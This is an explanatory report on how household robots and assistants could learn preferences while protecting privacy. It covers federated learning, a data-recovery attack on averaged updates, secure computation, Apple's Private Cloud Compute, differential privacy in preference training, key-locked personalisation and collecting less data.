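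Adding masks takes little computing, but each pair of devices has to agree on a mask, and a thousand devices form 499,500 pairs. If household C's robot loses its connection before it sends anything, the numbers from A and B add up to 2 instead of 7, because they still contain the masks shared with C. Engineers can fix this by having devices hold backup pieces of each other's masks, though this requires more messages.

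The protection also depends on who the other participants are. A company that secretly ran households B and C could subtract their counts from the total and work out A's. Even with honest participants, the total can reveal what individual households did. A total of 21 would mean that all three households had postponed the vacuuming every night. If A left the programme and the total fell from 13 to 8 while the others kept to their habits, A's count was probably 5.

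### Recovering sentences from the average

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, November 2026) showed that an attacker can steal training data without seeing anyone else's individual update. The attacker is an ordinary participant who follows all the rules, receives the shared model before and after each round, works out the average update from the difference, and subtracts their own contribution.

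The attack then identifies which words occurred in the other participants' data and assembles them into likely sentences. It tests each sentence by calculating the update that sentence would have caused and checking whether the average contains that update. It subtracts the effects of the sentences it confirms, which makes the remaining ones easier to find.

In one test, four other participants had each contributed 32 short extracts from film reviews. The attack recovered 100 of the 128 extracts word for word and produced no false ones. It found 51 on the first pass and the other 49 only after it began subtracting. On larger mixtures of text, where earlier attacks had failed, it recovered up to 80.2% of the sentences.

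Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this attack, because the attack uses only the average, which every participant can calculate. Federated learning may even expose users' data to other customers. In this form of it, a stranger who buys the same robot receives a new copy of the model after every training step, which doesn't happen when a company collects recordings centrally.

The attack recovered only about 40% of sentences when the average combined 512 of them, and almost none from much larger mixtures, so a company with a million robots could protect people by averaging updates from thousands of robots at a time. It works best on one family of language model designs, and Shrikanth and colleagues tested it on text, not on camera footage or robot movements. Capping the size of the updates made no difference. Adding random noise to them reduced exact recovery to zero at every noise level tested,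 but noise can also make the model less accurate.

Relying on these limits for long would be unwise. *TIGER* (2026), which presents another attack, warns that the failure of existing attacks may make the method look safer than it is. *SOMP* (2026), designed to recover text from combined updates, recovered no exact sentence in the November tests, but the newer attack succeeded eight months after *SOMP* appeared.

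### Computing on data that nobody can read

Secure aggregation is a simple case of secure multiparty computation, the method Russell relies on. More general versions can calculate almost anything. In one common design, a robot splits each number into two random-looking shares. To report a count of 5, it sends 62 to the manufacturer and 43 to an independent organisation. The shares add up to 105, and keeping only the last two digits gives 5, but neither share alone reveals anything about the count.

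Each organisation can add up the shares it holds from many households, and the two then combine only their totals. To multiply two hidden numbers, however, they have to exchange messages, and training a neural network takes an enormous number of multiplications, so it creates a lot of network traffic and delay. Somebody also has to pay the second organisation, and customers have to trust it not to hand over its shares.

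Raluca Ada Popa, a security researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that most privacy techniques amount to software walls around data, and that attackers always get through software eventually. She preferred secure multiparty computation because companies could not see the personal data even if they wanted to. In the two-organisation design, this holds only as long as the organisations don't cooperate, so users have to trust them not to, rather than trust one company's software.

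Homomorphic encryption does not need a second organisation. The household encrypts its data and keeps the key, the company computes on the data without decrypting it, and the household decrypts the answer. This would suit a robot that needs a large model in the cloud, but it is extremely slow. Christie and colleagues report that a neural network took up to ten million times as long as normal to run this way in their tests. At that rate, a decision that usually takes a hundredth of a second would take more than a day. Simple sums are much faster, so the method is more realistic for counting how many homes postponed the vacuuming than for controlling a robot as it loads a dishwasher.

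### Apple's sealed cloud

In Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024, the data is readable inside the server, so the computing runs at normal speed, but Apple has designed the server so that nobody can look inside. The user's device checks that the server is running software that Apple has published, then encrypts the request so that only such a server can open it. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires the server to delete everything after answering and keep no data, even in logs or for debugging.

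As Dittmar and colleagues point out, cryptography cannot force a server to delete data it has read, so the deletion promise depends on the software. They sent their own requests to the system between December 2025 and March 2026 and found that its answers didn't depend on earlier requests. This is consistent with the servers deleting the data, but a server could also keep a secret log that never affects its answers.

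They also found two flaws. The "one-time" tokens that authorise requests worked between two and five times. The tokens also contained a value that could link requests from the same user, although Apple gives the pieces needed to do this only to the server that handles the request. Neither flaw let an outsider read what people had asked.

In June 2026, Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. According to The Next Web (2026), the rebuilt Siri handles simple requests on the device and sends moderately complex ones to Apple's own servers. It also uses a 1.2-trillion-parameter model based on Google's Gemini, which runs on Nvidia chips in Google Cloud. Apple says it still controls the software there, keeps a ledger of the hardware that nobody can alter unnoticed, and will publish the programs for inspection. However, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* said the Google servers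 would reach the full set of protections only gradually over the summer, so people who tried the early preview relied on an incomplete version. Dittmar and colleagues had finished their experiments before the expansion.

Apple's promise covers answering requests. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *PCC* (2024), observed that Apple probably could not keep the promise if it used the same system for training, because training retains data. A household can use a large model privately in a sealed cloud, but under Apple's rules the model learns nothing from the household's requests. The device therefore has to store the household's preferences and send the relevant ones with each request.

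### What the result still reveals

| Method | Who should not see the raw data | Who may still learn something | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-device processing | The maker and its contractors | Anyone with the password or the device | Smaller models, no pooling |
| Federated learning | The maker and its contractors | The maker, from each update, and other participants | Training on every device |
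| Federated learning with secure aggregation | The maker and its contractors | Anyone who receives the average | Coordination between devices |
| Secure multiparty computation | Each organisation on its own | Organisations that combine their shares, and anyone who gets the result | Traffic, delay and a second organisation |
| Homomorphic encryption | The company doing the computing | Whoever holds the key | Up to ten million times slower |
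| Sealed cloud | The cloud operator's staff | Anyone who breaks the hardware or software | Special servers, and trust in their makers |

Secure computation is supposed to give the same result as ordinary computation. If ordinary training on everyone's recordings would produce a model that repeats a customer's address, training under perfect encryption would too, because encryption hides the recordings but not the model's output. Russell is right that companies can pool information without collecting it in readable form, but "in any way" is too strong. Whether pooling compromises anyone's privacy depends on what the finished model reveals, and secure multiparty computation does not limit that.

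Personalisation is harder still, because its result is meant to be about one household. Engineers can add noise to statistics about a group, but the computer scientist Aleksandra Korolova told Scientific American that such strategies don't reveal insights about an individual, which is presumably what an assistant most needs. If a robot is to keep quiet after nine, its preference model has to contain that preference in a form the robot can use, so engineers can only choose which machine holds the model and who has the key.

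### Federated learning from human preferences

Researchers have combined federated learning with the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences, in which people choose the better of two answers. In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) keep each user's questions and choices on the user's device. The device trains a selector, a model that predicts which of two answers the user would pick. The server averages the selectors from many devices, uses the averaged selector to choose between pairs of answers from its own chatbot, and trains the chatbot to produce more answers like the chosen ones.

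The researchers simulated this with public data from 53 people who had compared summaries. An AI judge preferred the summaries of a two-billion-parameter chatbot to human-written ones 67% of the time before training and 87% afterwards. The selector used in that training had only half a billion parameters, which is encouraging for home devices. On general questions, the chatbot's win rate against GPT-4 rose only from 2.4% to 4.6%. The summaries were also an easy case because the people who judged them had met regularly to agree on standards, which households don't do.

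In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated users who disagree. Half had data that rewarded helpful answers, and half had data that rewarded harmless ones. A single averaged model serves neither group well, so their method describes each user with 32 numbers, along with 32 more for the uncertainty in each, and adjusts the model to match. With 100 users, a two-billion-parameter chatbot trained this way beat the untrained version 60% of the time on helpfulness and 92% on harmlessness. A method by Wu and colleagues that groups similar users achieved 43% and 76%.

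The 64 numbers take up only 256 bytes, but they are a compressed model of one user's preferences. Each device sends its numbers to the server, which uses them to group users and passes them on to other participants. Secure aggregation can't simply be added, because the server needs each user's numbers to form the groups. The method gets better results than averaging because it gives the server more information about each person. In this experiment, the numbers had to separate only two kinds of user. A summary that also captured someone's habits around guests, medicine and sleep would be much more sensitive.

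Privacy methods can also restrict how a company settles disagreements between users. Suppose three households rate two policies for papers left on a desk, from 0 to 1. Tidying the papers gets 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and leaving them alone gets 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. Tidying has the higher average, 0.63 against 0.57, but leaving the papers alone is much better for the least satisfied household. With secure aggregation, the company's server receives only the totals, so the company would pick tidying without learning that one household strongly dislikes it.

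Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared rules for combining participants' preferences, using survey answers from many countries and treating each country as one participant. The countries kept their data and sent back only scores for the model's answers. A rule that gave more weight to countries the model had served badly scored about 0.99 out of 1 on two of the fairness measures and remained competitive on overall agreement with people's answers. The rule requires the server to keep a history of each participant's scores. This is harmless when the participant is a country, but a history of one household's scores on thousands of questions would be another model of that household's preferences.

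A company could collect less data about users' preferences. *Efficient Federated RLHF via Zeroth-Order Policy Optimization* (2026) uses one bit of feedback at a time, recording which of two behaviours most members of a panel preferred. A majority vote usually hides individual votes, but it also leaves out how strongly the minority objected.

### Locking a robot's habits behind a key

Christie and colleagues deal with a different audience, the next person to use the robot. Their method, PRoP, stores personalised behaviour in the robot's neural network so that it appears only when the user supplies a key, such as a password. A small extra network turns the key into a list of multipliers δ, which change the signals z inside one layer of the robot's network:

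z_next = f(W · (δ × z) + b)

W and b are the layer's ordinary parameters, f is a fixed function, and each multiplier applies to one signal. As an unrealistically simple example, suppose a robot is about to make a sandwich and its network's signals for mustard and ketchup are both 2. If one user's key produces the multipliers 0.1 and 0.9, the signals become 0.2 and 1.8, and the robot reaches for the ketchup.

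During training, the network learns to behave as the user wants when it receives the right key, and to keep its factory behaviour when it receives a random wrong key, a key very close to the right one, or no key.

In simulations of movement, reaching with a robot arm and recognising handwritten digits, PRoP generally beat two other ways of feeding a key into a network. It leaked less than they did when the key was wrong by one bit. One network could serve about 16 users before its performance began to fall, which is enough for a family whose members want separate profiles but far too few for a manufacturer's shared model.

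The researchers then asked 12 people to log in with a password and order a sandwich. A robot arm made sandwiches using each person's own key, a random key and a key that was off by one bit. On average, PRoP got the orders right more often than the alternatives and revealed them less often when given the wrong key, but with so few people, not all of the differences were statistically significant.

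PRoP assumes that nobody can imitate another user's key, and its experiments did not test what happens when a key is stolen. A thief would get all of the owner's personalised behaviour, since the network recognises the owner only by the key. Christie and colleagues suggest that a face or voice could also serve as a key, but people show their faces and voices to everyone they meet and can't replace them after a theft. An owner can choose a new password, but the stolen one will keep working until somebody retrains the network to ignore it.

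An intruder who copies the network could also try to guess the key, with no limit on attempts. The sandwich study used 32-bit keys. There are about 4.3 billion of these, and trying them all at a million guesses a second would take about 72 minutes. The simulations used 128-bit keys, which are far too numerous to search unless people choose passwords that are easy to guess. The researchers call the personal behaviour "mathematically inaccessible" without the key. They support this with tests on samples of wrong keys, which are much weaker evidence than the proofs behind ordinary encryption.

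PRoP doesn't necessarily hide the user's data from the manufacturer either. Whoever trains the network needs the user's key and examples of what the user wants, so these stay hidden from the manufacturer only if the training happens on the robot.

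## How much accuracy is lost when noise is added to protect people's answers?

Adding random noise can limit what a finished result reveals about each household, which encryption alone doesn't do. Noise also makes the result less accurate. The loss ranges from negligible to large enough to make the result useless, depending mostly on how many households take part and whether they trust the company with their real answers.

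### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a guarantee that a published result would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, use the standard definition. A randomised procedure M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set E of possible results,

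P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ

The privacy budget, ε, sets how far the two probabilities may differ, and a smaller ε means more privacy. The second number, δ, allows for a rare failure of the guarantee. Cho and Sun set δ to one in 100,000.

If δ is zero, a result can multiply anyone's odds about one household's record by at most e^ε, even if they already know everyone else's data. Suppose an insurer thinks a household is equally likely to have answered yes or no. At ε = 1, the result can raise the insurer's confidence in one answer to at most 73%. The limit is 52.5% at ε = 0.1 and 99.97% at ε = 8, which is almost no protection. Real attackers usually learn much less than the maximum, but this isn't guaranteed.

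The limit also applies to facts that nobody asked about. In an earlier example, three postponed vacuumings raised the probability that someone in the home works nights from 5% to about 50%. If the robot had added noise to its report of those three choices, with a total budget of 1, the report could have raised the probability to at most 12.5%.

Differential privacy does not prevent learning about people in general. A company might learn from a million homes' data that households that postpone evening vacuuming often include a night worker. A visitor could then apply that finding to a household that never shared any data.

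Once a procedure has added noise, the company can use the output however it likes without further privacy loss, as long as it doesn't return to the original data. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses this property to generate artificial preference data that engineers can reuse to train many models. Each return to the original data uses more of the privacy budget. In the simplest accounting the budgets add up, so a company that collects one noisy answer a month from a household at ε = 1 reaches a total of ε = 12 for that household after a year.

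### Flipping answers at random

Companies often learn preferences by asking people to choose between two options. The usual description of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

This is the earlier formula for noisily rational choice with only two options, and with β included in the rewards r.

Randomised response hides which option a person chose. Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 to stop people from giving evasive answers in surveys. In a modern version, the device reports the household's true answer with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = 1, that probability is 0.731. A household can plausibly deny any single answer, because the device might have flipped it.

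The company knows how often devices flip answers, so it can correct for this across many households. In the earlier example, 34% of owners want the robot to tidy papers left on a desk. If 10,000 owners answer, their devices will report about 4,261 yeses, of which 2,486 are true and 1,775 are flipped noes. To recover the 34%, the company subtracts the 26.9% flip rate from the reported 42.6% and divides by 0.462, the difference between 73.1% and 26.9%.

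The division also magnifies random error, by 1/0.462, or about 2.16. The general formula for this factor is

c(ε) = (e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1)

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so for an evenly split question the company needs c(ε)² times as many answers to match the accuracy it would get without noise.

| Privacy budget ε | Chance that the device tells the truth | Answers needed, compared with no noise | Margin of error with 10,000 answers |
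|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 1 | ±1.0 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 1.2 times | ±1.1 points |
| 1 | 73.1% | 4.7 times | ±2.1 points |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 17 times | ±4.0 points |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 400 times | ±20 points |

A manufacturer with a million customers could easily tolerate the loss of accuracy at ε = 1. At ε = 0.1, a million noisy answers would be about as accurate as 2,500 exact ones, which is still enough for a decent opinion poll.

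The company also has to correct for the flips when it fits a preference model. At ε = 1, a resident who chooses quiet 80% of the time will appear to choose it 64% of the time. Without a correction, the Bradley-Terry model would estimate the difference in reward as 0.57 instead of the true 1.4, and the robot would act as if the resident cared much less about quiet than they do.

Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, make the correction by including the flip probability in the model and choosing the preferences that make the reported answers most likely. They prove that this ordinary method is close to the best possible, although earlier researchers had suggested it would be needlessly inaccurate and designed special formulas to replace it. They also prove that the error in the trained model grows in proportion to c(ε), as it does in the simple poll.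 A better training method therefore cannot remove the loss of accuracy caused by adding noise on the device.

Their paper also covers false data, which the correction can magnify. Suppose that hackers make 1% of devices always answer yes to an evenly split question. This shifts the company's estimate by half a percentage point without noise, about one point at ε = 1, and ten points at ε = 0.1. Collecting more answers doesn't help if the same share of them is false. The correction doesn't exaggerate the effect of a false answer entered before the device adds its noise, such as when a toddler presses the wrong button, because that answer goes through the same flips as a real one.

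Weng and colleagues prove a tighter limit than earlier work on the error caused by false answers. If a share α of the answers is false before the device adds noise, the resulting error is at most proportional to α, whereas the previous limit was proportional to its square root. For α = 1%, the limit is 0.01 instead of 0.1, ignoring constants. The improvement comes from a better proof about an existing training method, so companies already using that method would benefit without changing anything.

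### Protecting a household's whole history

A robot may learn from thousands of choices by the same household, and adding noise to each choice separately does not protect the household. If a device reports 100 answers to the same question at ε = 1, with a new random flip each time, about 73 of them will be true, so anyone who sees the reports will know what the household wants.

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, instead require the result to remain almost equally likely if all of one person's answers change. The simplest way to do this is to divide the privacy budget equally among the answers. With a total budget of ε = 1 and 100 answers, each answer gets 0.01, so the device reports the true answer 50.25% of the time. It then takes about 40,000 noisy answers to match one exact answer, so all 100 together are worth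 about 0.0025 exact answers. If the household spent the whole budget on one question and skipped the other 99, that answer would be worth 0.21 exact answers, about 85 times as much.

A company with 100 questions and a million customers can therefore get more accurate results by having each device pick one question at random and use its whole privacy budget on it. The margin of error on an evenly split question is then about ±2 points, compared with about ±20 points if every household answers every question. The company still learns what people want on all 100 questions, but it can't tell whether the people who want quiet also want their papers left alone.

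These calculations assume that noise is added on the device and that the budgets add up, which is called basic composition. If the household accepts a failure probability δ of one in 100,000, a more refined standard formula allows each of the 100 answers a budget of about 0.02. Together they are then worth about 0.01 exact answers, which is four times better than under basic composition but still very poor.

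Adding noise to the total instead of to each household's answer helps much more. If 10,000 households send their real answers to a company they trust, the company can count the yeses and then add noise. At ε = 1, noise of one or two households is typically enough, because one household can change the count by only one. Even if the company divides that ε among 100 questions, each total will typically be off by about 140 households, or 1.4 percentage points. If the devices added the noise instead, the typical error would be about 100 percentage points, making the answers useless.

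Results are therefore much less accurate when households don't trust the company with their answers. Secure aggregation is a compromise. Each device can add a small part of the noise before masking its number, and the company sees only the noisy total.

### Tests on language models

Researchers have tested these methods mainly on chatbots. Training often starts with a reward model, which predicts people's choices, as the selector did in the federated experiments. The chatbot then learns from the reward model. Both steps can leak information about the people who supplied the preferences, and earlier methods often added noise to both.

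Cho and Sun, of Purdue University, add noise only when training the reward model. An ordinary chatbot then writes several replies to each question, and the reward model picks the best. This step uses none of the original preference data, so it causes no further loss of privacy. The noise also doesn't degrade the chatbot itself.

Their theory gives a reason for optimism about large datasets. The gap between the resulting behaviour and the best possible behaviour is at most roughly proportional to

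d/n + d/(n²ε²)

Here n is the number of preference records and d is the number of features that the reward model uses. The first part is ordinary sampling error, and the second is the error added by protecting privacy. The second part shrinks faster as data accumulates, and it becomes the smaller of the two above about 1/ε² records, or about 100 records at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. With randomised response, the company needs 400 times as many answers however many it already has. The difference arises because Cho and Sun's method lets the company see the real records.

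In simulations with 1,000 records, ε = 1 and strict limits on how far training could change the system's behaviour, their method achieved 57% of the possible improvement. A method that added noise directly to the behaviour made it much worse than before training. But with looser limits and only 100 records, their method did worse than the direct method.

Cho and Sun also trained a reward model on 32,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful reply. The model used features from Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model. At ε = 0.5, 1 and 2, it picked the reply people preferred in 58.93%, 59.44% and 59.69% of new pairs. Guessing would score 50%. Two other private methods scored about 52 to 53%, but the comparison is loose because those methods trained chatbots, which Cho and Sun tested by measuring which reply each was more likely to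 write. They also trained only 2,049 numbers in their own model, compared with 102,400 in the others.

Quadrupling the privacy budget improved the score by less than one point, so something other than noise was probably the main limit on accuracy. The researchers suspect the fixed features. Their results table doesn't show how much accuracy was lost to noise, because it has no score for the same reward model trained without it.

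Zhang and colleagues' method protects all of a user's choices. For each user, it averages the changes to the reward model implied by their answers. Averages over many answers tend to be similar across users, so the method can discard outliers and hide any one user's contribution with less noise. In theory, if every user gives four times as many answers, this method's error halves, whereas the error in randomised response doubles.

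The practical results were less encouraging. The researchers trained a chatbot on choices between summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 choices from each of 1,800 users, and asked GPT-4 to compare the chatbot's summaries from before and after this training. With Gemma-2-2B at ε = 3, the stricter privacy setting, the trained version won only 39% of the time, so the noisy training had made it worse. None of the private methods reached 50% at that setting. At ε = 8, the trained version won 63% of the time. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, the researchers used ten answers from each of 2,500 users, and the method did better than the other private methods.

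The budget at which training worked, ε = 8, offers little formal protection. But 1,800 users is very few for a robot manufacturer, and the same noise would matter far less among a million. Adding users helps more than collecting more answers from each user. When the researchers fixed the total number of answers in each training step and raised the number per user from 5 to 50, the effective noise at ε = 3 more than tripled. At ε = 1 with 50 answers per user, their method needed slightly more noise than a simpler alternative.

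Weng and colleagues tested randomised response on GPT2-large, a small, old language model. They used 1,442 pairs of replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one safe and one unsafe reply. At ε = 0.5, randomised response flips about 38% of the labels. Even so, another language model judged the trained model's replies better than those of the version before preference training in about 61 to 62% of comparisons. The three training formulas they compared performed about equally well, as their theory predicts. They report no score for training without noise.

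| | What the guarantee covers | Training data | ε | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and Sun | One record, including the text | 32,000 pairs of replies | 0.5, 1 and 2 | Picks the preferred reply 58.9%, 59.4% and 59.7% of the time |
| Zhang and colleagues | All of one user's choices, but not the text | 1,800 users, 50 choices each | 3 and 8 | Beats the starting model 39% and 63% of the time |
| Weng and colleagues | One choice, but not the text | 1,442 pairs of replies | 0.5 | Beats the starting model 61 to 62% of the time |

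The scores measure different things, so they don't show which method is best. The second column matters more for household products. Leaving the text unprotected may be reasonable when people compare summaries of public Reddit posts. At home, the text might be a question about whether the robot should remind someone in front of guests to take their insulin, which reveals a diagnosis whatever the answer is. Cho and Sun protect the text for this reason. Their example is a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks a chatbot about changing Parkinson's medication. But they protect one record at a time, and a household with 100 records, each protected at ε = 1, would have a guarantee of only ε = 100.

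Treating the text as public makes large models much easier to train. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) observe that if someone had preferred the other reply, the model's update would differ only along a single direction, which anyone can calculate from the text. They add noise only along that direction instead of to billions of parameters, and report training models of up to 32 billion parameters without a notable loss of quality. A manufacturer could use this method with invented situations, which paid volunteers could judge without describing their own homes.

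### Personalisation and joint differential privacy

All these methods suit pooling data across households, where no single household should affect the result much, but not personalisation, because a robot cannot adapt to its owner's tastes if its behaviour barely depends on the owner's data.

Suppose a robot must decide once whether to keep quiet after nine, and the decision has to satisfy ordinary differential privacy at ε = 1. It can be at most 2.7 times as likely to choose quiet for a household that wants quiet as for one that would rather it cleaned. The highest accuracy it can guarantee both kinds of household is 73%. To be right 99% of the time it needs an ε of about 4.6, and then anyone who observes the decision can be 99% sure what the household wants. Noise that misleads an observer also makes the robot act against the owner's wishes, because both see the same behaviour.

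Joint differential privacy treats them differently. It requires that the results everyone else receives barely depend on one household's data, but lets that household's own result depend on its data completely. For each household i, and any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in that household's data, the condition is

P(M₋ᵢ(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε · P(M₋ᵢ(D′) ∈ E) + δ

M₋ᵢ stands for the results given to all households except i. Your robot can keep quiet after nine every night, and your neighbours' robots can't reveal that you want it to.

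*Private Model Personalization Revisited* (Snedeker, Zhou and Bassily, 2025) describes the billboard model, in which a company learns something general from everybody's data, adds noise, and publishes the noisy version to all households. Each device then combines the published information with its household's data and never shares the result.

In their method, the company publishes a small set of patterns in what people want. One pattern might combine quiet evenings with dim lights. If 1,000 numbers describe a household's preferences but ten patterns capture most of the differences between households, the device needs to learn only ten numbers, each measuring how strongly one pattern applies to its household. The company and the devices find the patterns together in rounds. In each round, a device fits its ten numbers using the current patterns, then uses other data from the same household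 to calculate how the patterns should change. The server limits the size of each device's suggested change, averages the changes and adds noise. After the last round, each device fits its ten numbers again and keeps them.

Snedeker and colleagues prove their privacy guarantee for whole users, which is the kind a household needs. The error from the privacy noise shrinks with the square of the number of households. Another part of the error is roughly the number of patterns divided by the number of observations of the household itself. With ten patterns and 100 observations, that part stays at 0.1 on the formula's scale even if a million more households join. The shared patterns reduce how much a robot has to learn about its owner, but it still has to watch the owner or ask questions. The proof also assumes that preferences follow a simple linear formula, which may describe family life poorly.

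Joint differential privacy protects a household from other customers, but not from its own members or guests who see how the robot behaves. *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (2025) calls it the most common version of differential privacy in reinforcement learning, but argues that a system's policy needs its own protection if someone releases it. An owner who sells a robot without resetting it releases its policy.

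### Rare preferences

Noise can make rare preferences disappear from pooled data. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 households (1%) want the robot to stay out of a room while someone is praying. With exact answers, the company would estimate that number to within about 20 households. With randomised response at ε = 1, the margin is about 190, so the company couldn't tell whether anybody wanted this. To regain the original accuracy, it would need about 94 times as many answers, compared with 4.7 times for an evenly split question. Randomly flipping answers adds about as much noise when almost everyone agrees as when opinion is divided, but a rare preference is easier to obscure because fewer people hold it.

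If people trusted the company with their real answers, it could easily count those 100 households. This would help less with training a model, because the company doesn't know in advance which unusual preferences to count. Cho and Sun prove a limit on every differentially private method by comparing two hypothetical worlds that differ only in what people want in one rare situation. The output of such a method can't depend strongly on any one record, so the method can't easily distinguish the two worlds.

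*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) similarly finds that, in models that classify data, private training harms accuracy more on rare kinds of examples than on common ones, because a model has to memorise unusual details to get the rare ones right. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) warns that noise can reduce accuracy to nearly zero for a small group while it stays high for a large one.

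The size of the harm depends on the method. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that noise had no visible effect on one simple way of producing artificial data, apparently because the method was so crude that its other errors outweighed the effect of the noise. Fitting a separate model to each group generally made the results fairer, but under strong privacy protection it put the minority at a disadvantage, because noise distorts a model more when it is fitted to fewer people. A manufacturer that built a separate model for each religion or family type might run into the same problem.

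A robot that learns on its own could still serve a household with rare preferences, but a robot using the billboard model may not be able to. If none of the ten published patterns involves staying out of a room during prayers, no setting of the household's ten numbers can express that preference, however often the family corrects the robot. Even if the company asks for an eleventh pattern, the noisy estimate of that pattern may be poor. The error limit that Snedeker and colleagues prove depends heavily on how much households differ along the least common pattern. If only 1% of households show that pattern, the parts of the limit that come from pooling can be 10,000 times as large as if every household did.

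A simple way around this is to let the family write its own rule, such as "stay out of this room on Friday evenings", and store it on the robot, outside the shared model. The rule needs no noise because it never leaves the house. But any other family that wants the same rule will have to write it themselves.

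## Can an assistant learn enough by observing less?

A family can write its own rules for a robot, such as staying out of a room during prayers, so that the robot learns what they want without watching them. A device can also collect less data by asking questions, starting from general knowledge about homes, looking at a room once instead of for weeks, or using sensors that pick up less detail. How well this works depends on the task. Simulated robots found their way around homes just as well with maps that left out distances. Software that tidies to a particular person's taste placed about 60% of objects correctly after seeing five earlier arrangements. Robots that handle objects still depend mainly on colour images.

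### Asking well-chosen questions

In the ideal case, each yes-or-no answer rules out half of the remaining possibilities, so ten answers can separate 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely types of household. Each ideal answer carries one bit of information. A real one carries

I = H(q) − H(e), where H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂ (1 − p)

Here q is the probability that the robot hears "yes", and e is the probability that the answer is wrong. If 90% of households would say yes, a truthful answer carries 0.47 bits, because the robot could usually have guessed it. If households are evenly split but one answer in ten is wrong, an answer carries 0.53 bits. With both problems, it carries 0.21 bits, and the robot needs about 47 questions to learn as much as it would from ten ideal ones. Questions also overlap, since a household that wants quiet after nine may well want dim lights too.

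Serramia, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms*, explain why many answers to permission requests don't reflect people's preferences. Someone who would rather not share data with outside developers may still agree because they want to use the app now. People click through cookie banners in the same way, and many never change a default setting. If a robot asked about every closed door, people would soon answer just as carelessly. It should therefore ask only when the answer could change what it does and a wrong guess would matter.

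*PARAssist* describes what a robot must observe to learn users' preferences without asking. Its camera periodically checks where the user is and what they are doing, and it transcribes their conversations with other people. It then compares the tasks users do themselves with those they ask the robot to do. This could help older people who find it hard to demonstrate a task. But the robot still asks for the user's preference, by suggesting a few tasks for them to choose from.

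Answers reveal much less than that kind of record, but they aren't anonymous. If a million customers were spread evenly over 1,024 types, nearly 1,000 households would share each type. Twenty ideal answers would be enough to single out one household in a million.

### Starting from what language models already know

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about homes, so a robot that uses one doesn't have to watch a family to learn that milk goes in the fridge. TidyBot, a tidying robot from 2023, used a language model to infer someone's preferences from a few examples. According to *RoboTidy* (2025), TidyBot was not very robust when the surroundings varied.

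*Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) compared newer methods on an existing set of arrangements by 72 users. Each user had arranged objects on the same piece of furniture six times. The software used five of the arrangements to predict where objects went in the sixth.

| Method | What it works from | Objects placed correctly |
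|---|---|---|
| Small personal model | Five arrangements, with no general knowledge | 59% |
| GPT-4 with a method for sorting objects | Five arrangements and general knowledge | 59% |
| Both, with the language model handling uncertain cases | The same | 61% |
| APRICOT, without the questions it normally asks | A written summary of the five arrangements | 53% |
| Variant of TidyBot | One arrangement, picked at random | 44% |

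The small model matched GPT-4, even though it was trained without data from other people's homes and ran on an ordinary laptop processor. GPT-4 is old, and a newer model might do better. TidyBot scored low partly because it had only one arrangement to learn from. Still, the small model's result took only five lists of which object was on which shelf, and a household could supply those without a camera.

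A second, harder test used whole rooms and included objects that the user wanted the software to leave alone. The combined method got only 39% right. A language model, this time Llama 3.3 70B, was better than the personal model at choosing a place for an object (30% against 17%), but it recognised only 22% of the objects it should have left alone, while the personal model recognised 56%. General knowledge is a poor guide to when somebody wants no help. However, these users were invented and another language model had produced their arrangements, so the test provides little evidence of how often real people want a robot to leave things where they are.

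The personal model can run in the home, but the language model usually can't. In the first test, the combined method sent 23% of objects to the language model, with at least one object sent in 62% of scenes. In the second, the method sent 57%, and the language model ran on two data-centre chips that hardly any household would own. The maker would have to run that model in the cloud, perhaps a sealed one like Apple's.

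*Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (2026) describes a robot vacuum that decided whether to start cleaning without weeks of household records. GPT-4o used pictures from the robot's camera to work out what people in a living room were doing, then weighed cleanliness against respect for them. The researchers judged it successful overall, though in only one room. Such a robot might not need people to postpone cleaning several times before it learns to wait, because general knowledge can replace much of the history it would otherwise collect. It still needs pictures of the people in the room to tell what is happening now.

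### Reading a room once

A room also holds evidence of what people did before the robot arrived. The method that Shah and colleagues developed looks for the preferences θ that make the present state of the room, s₀, most likely:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(τ | θ)

The sum runs over every history τ that could have ended with the room in this state. Suppose that a resident who didn't care about a vase would break it on 5% of walks across the room, while one who did care never would. After 20 walks, the vase would still be intact with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, if the resident didn't care about it. A robot that started with even odds and found the vase intact would then put the probability that the resident cares about it at 74%. After 100 walks, that probability would be 99.4%.

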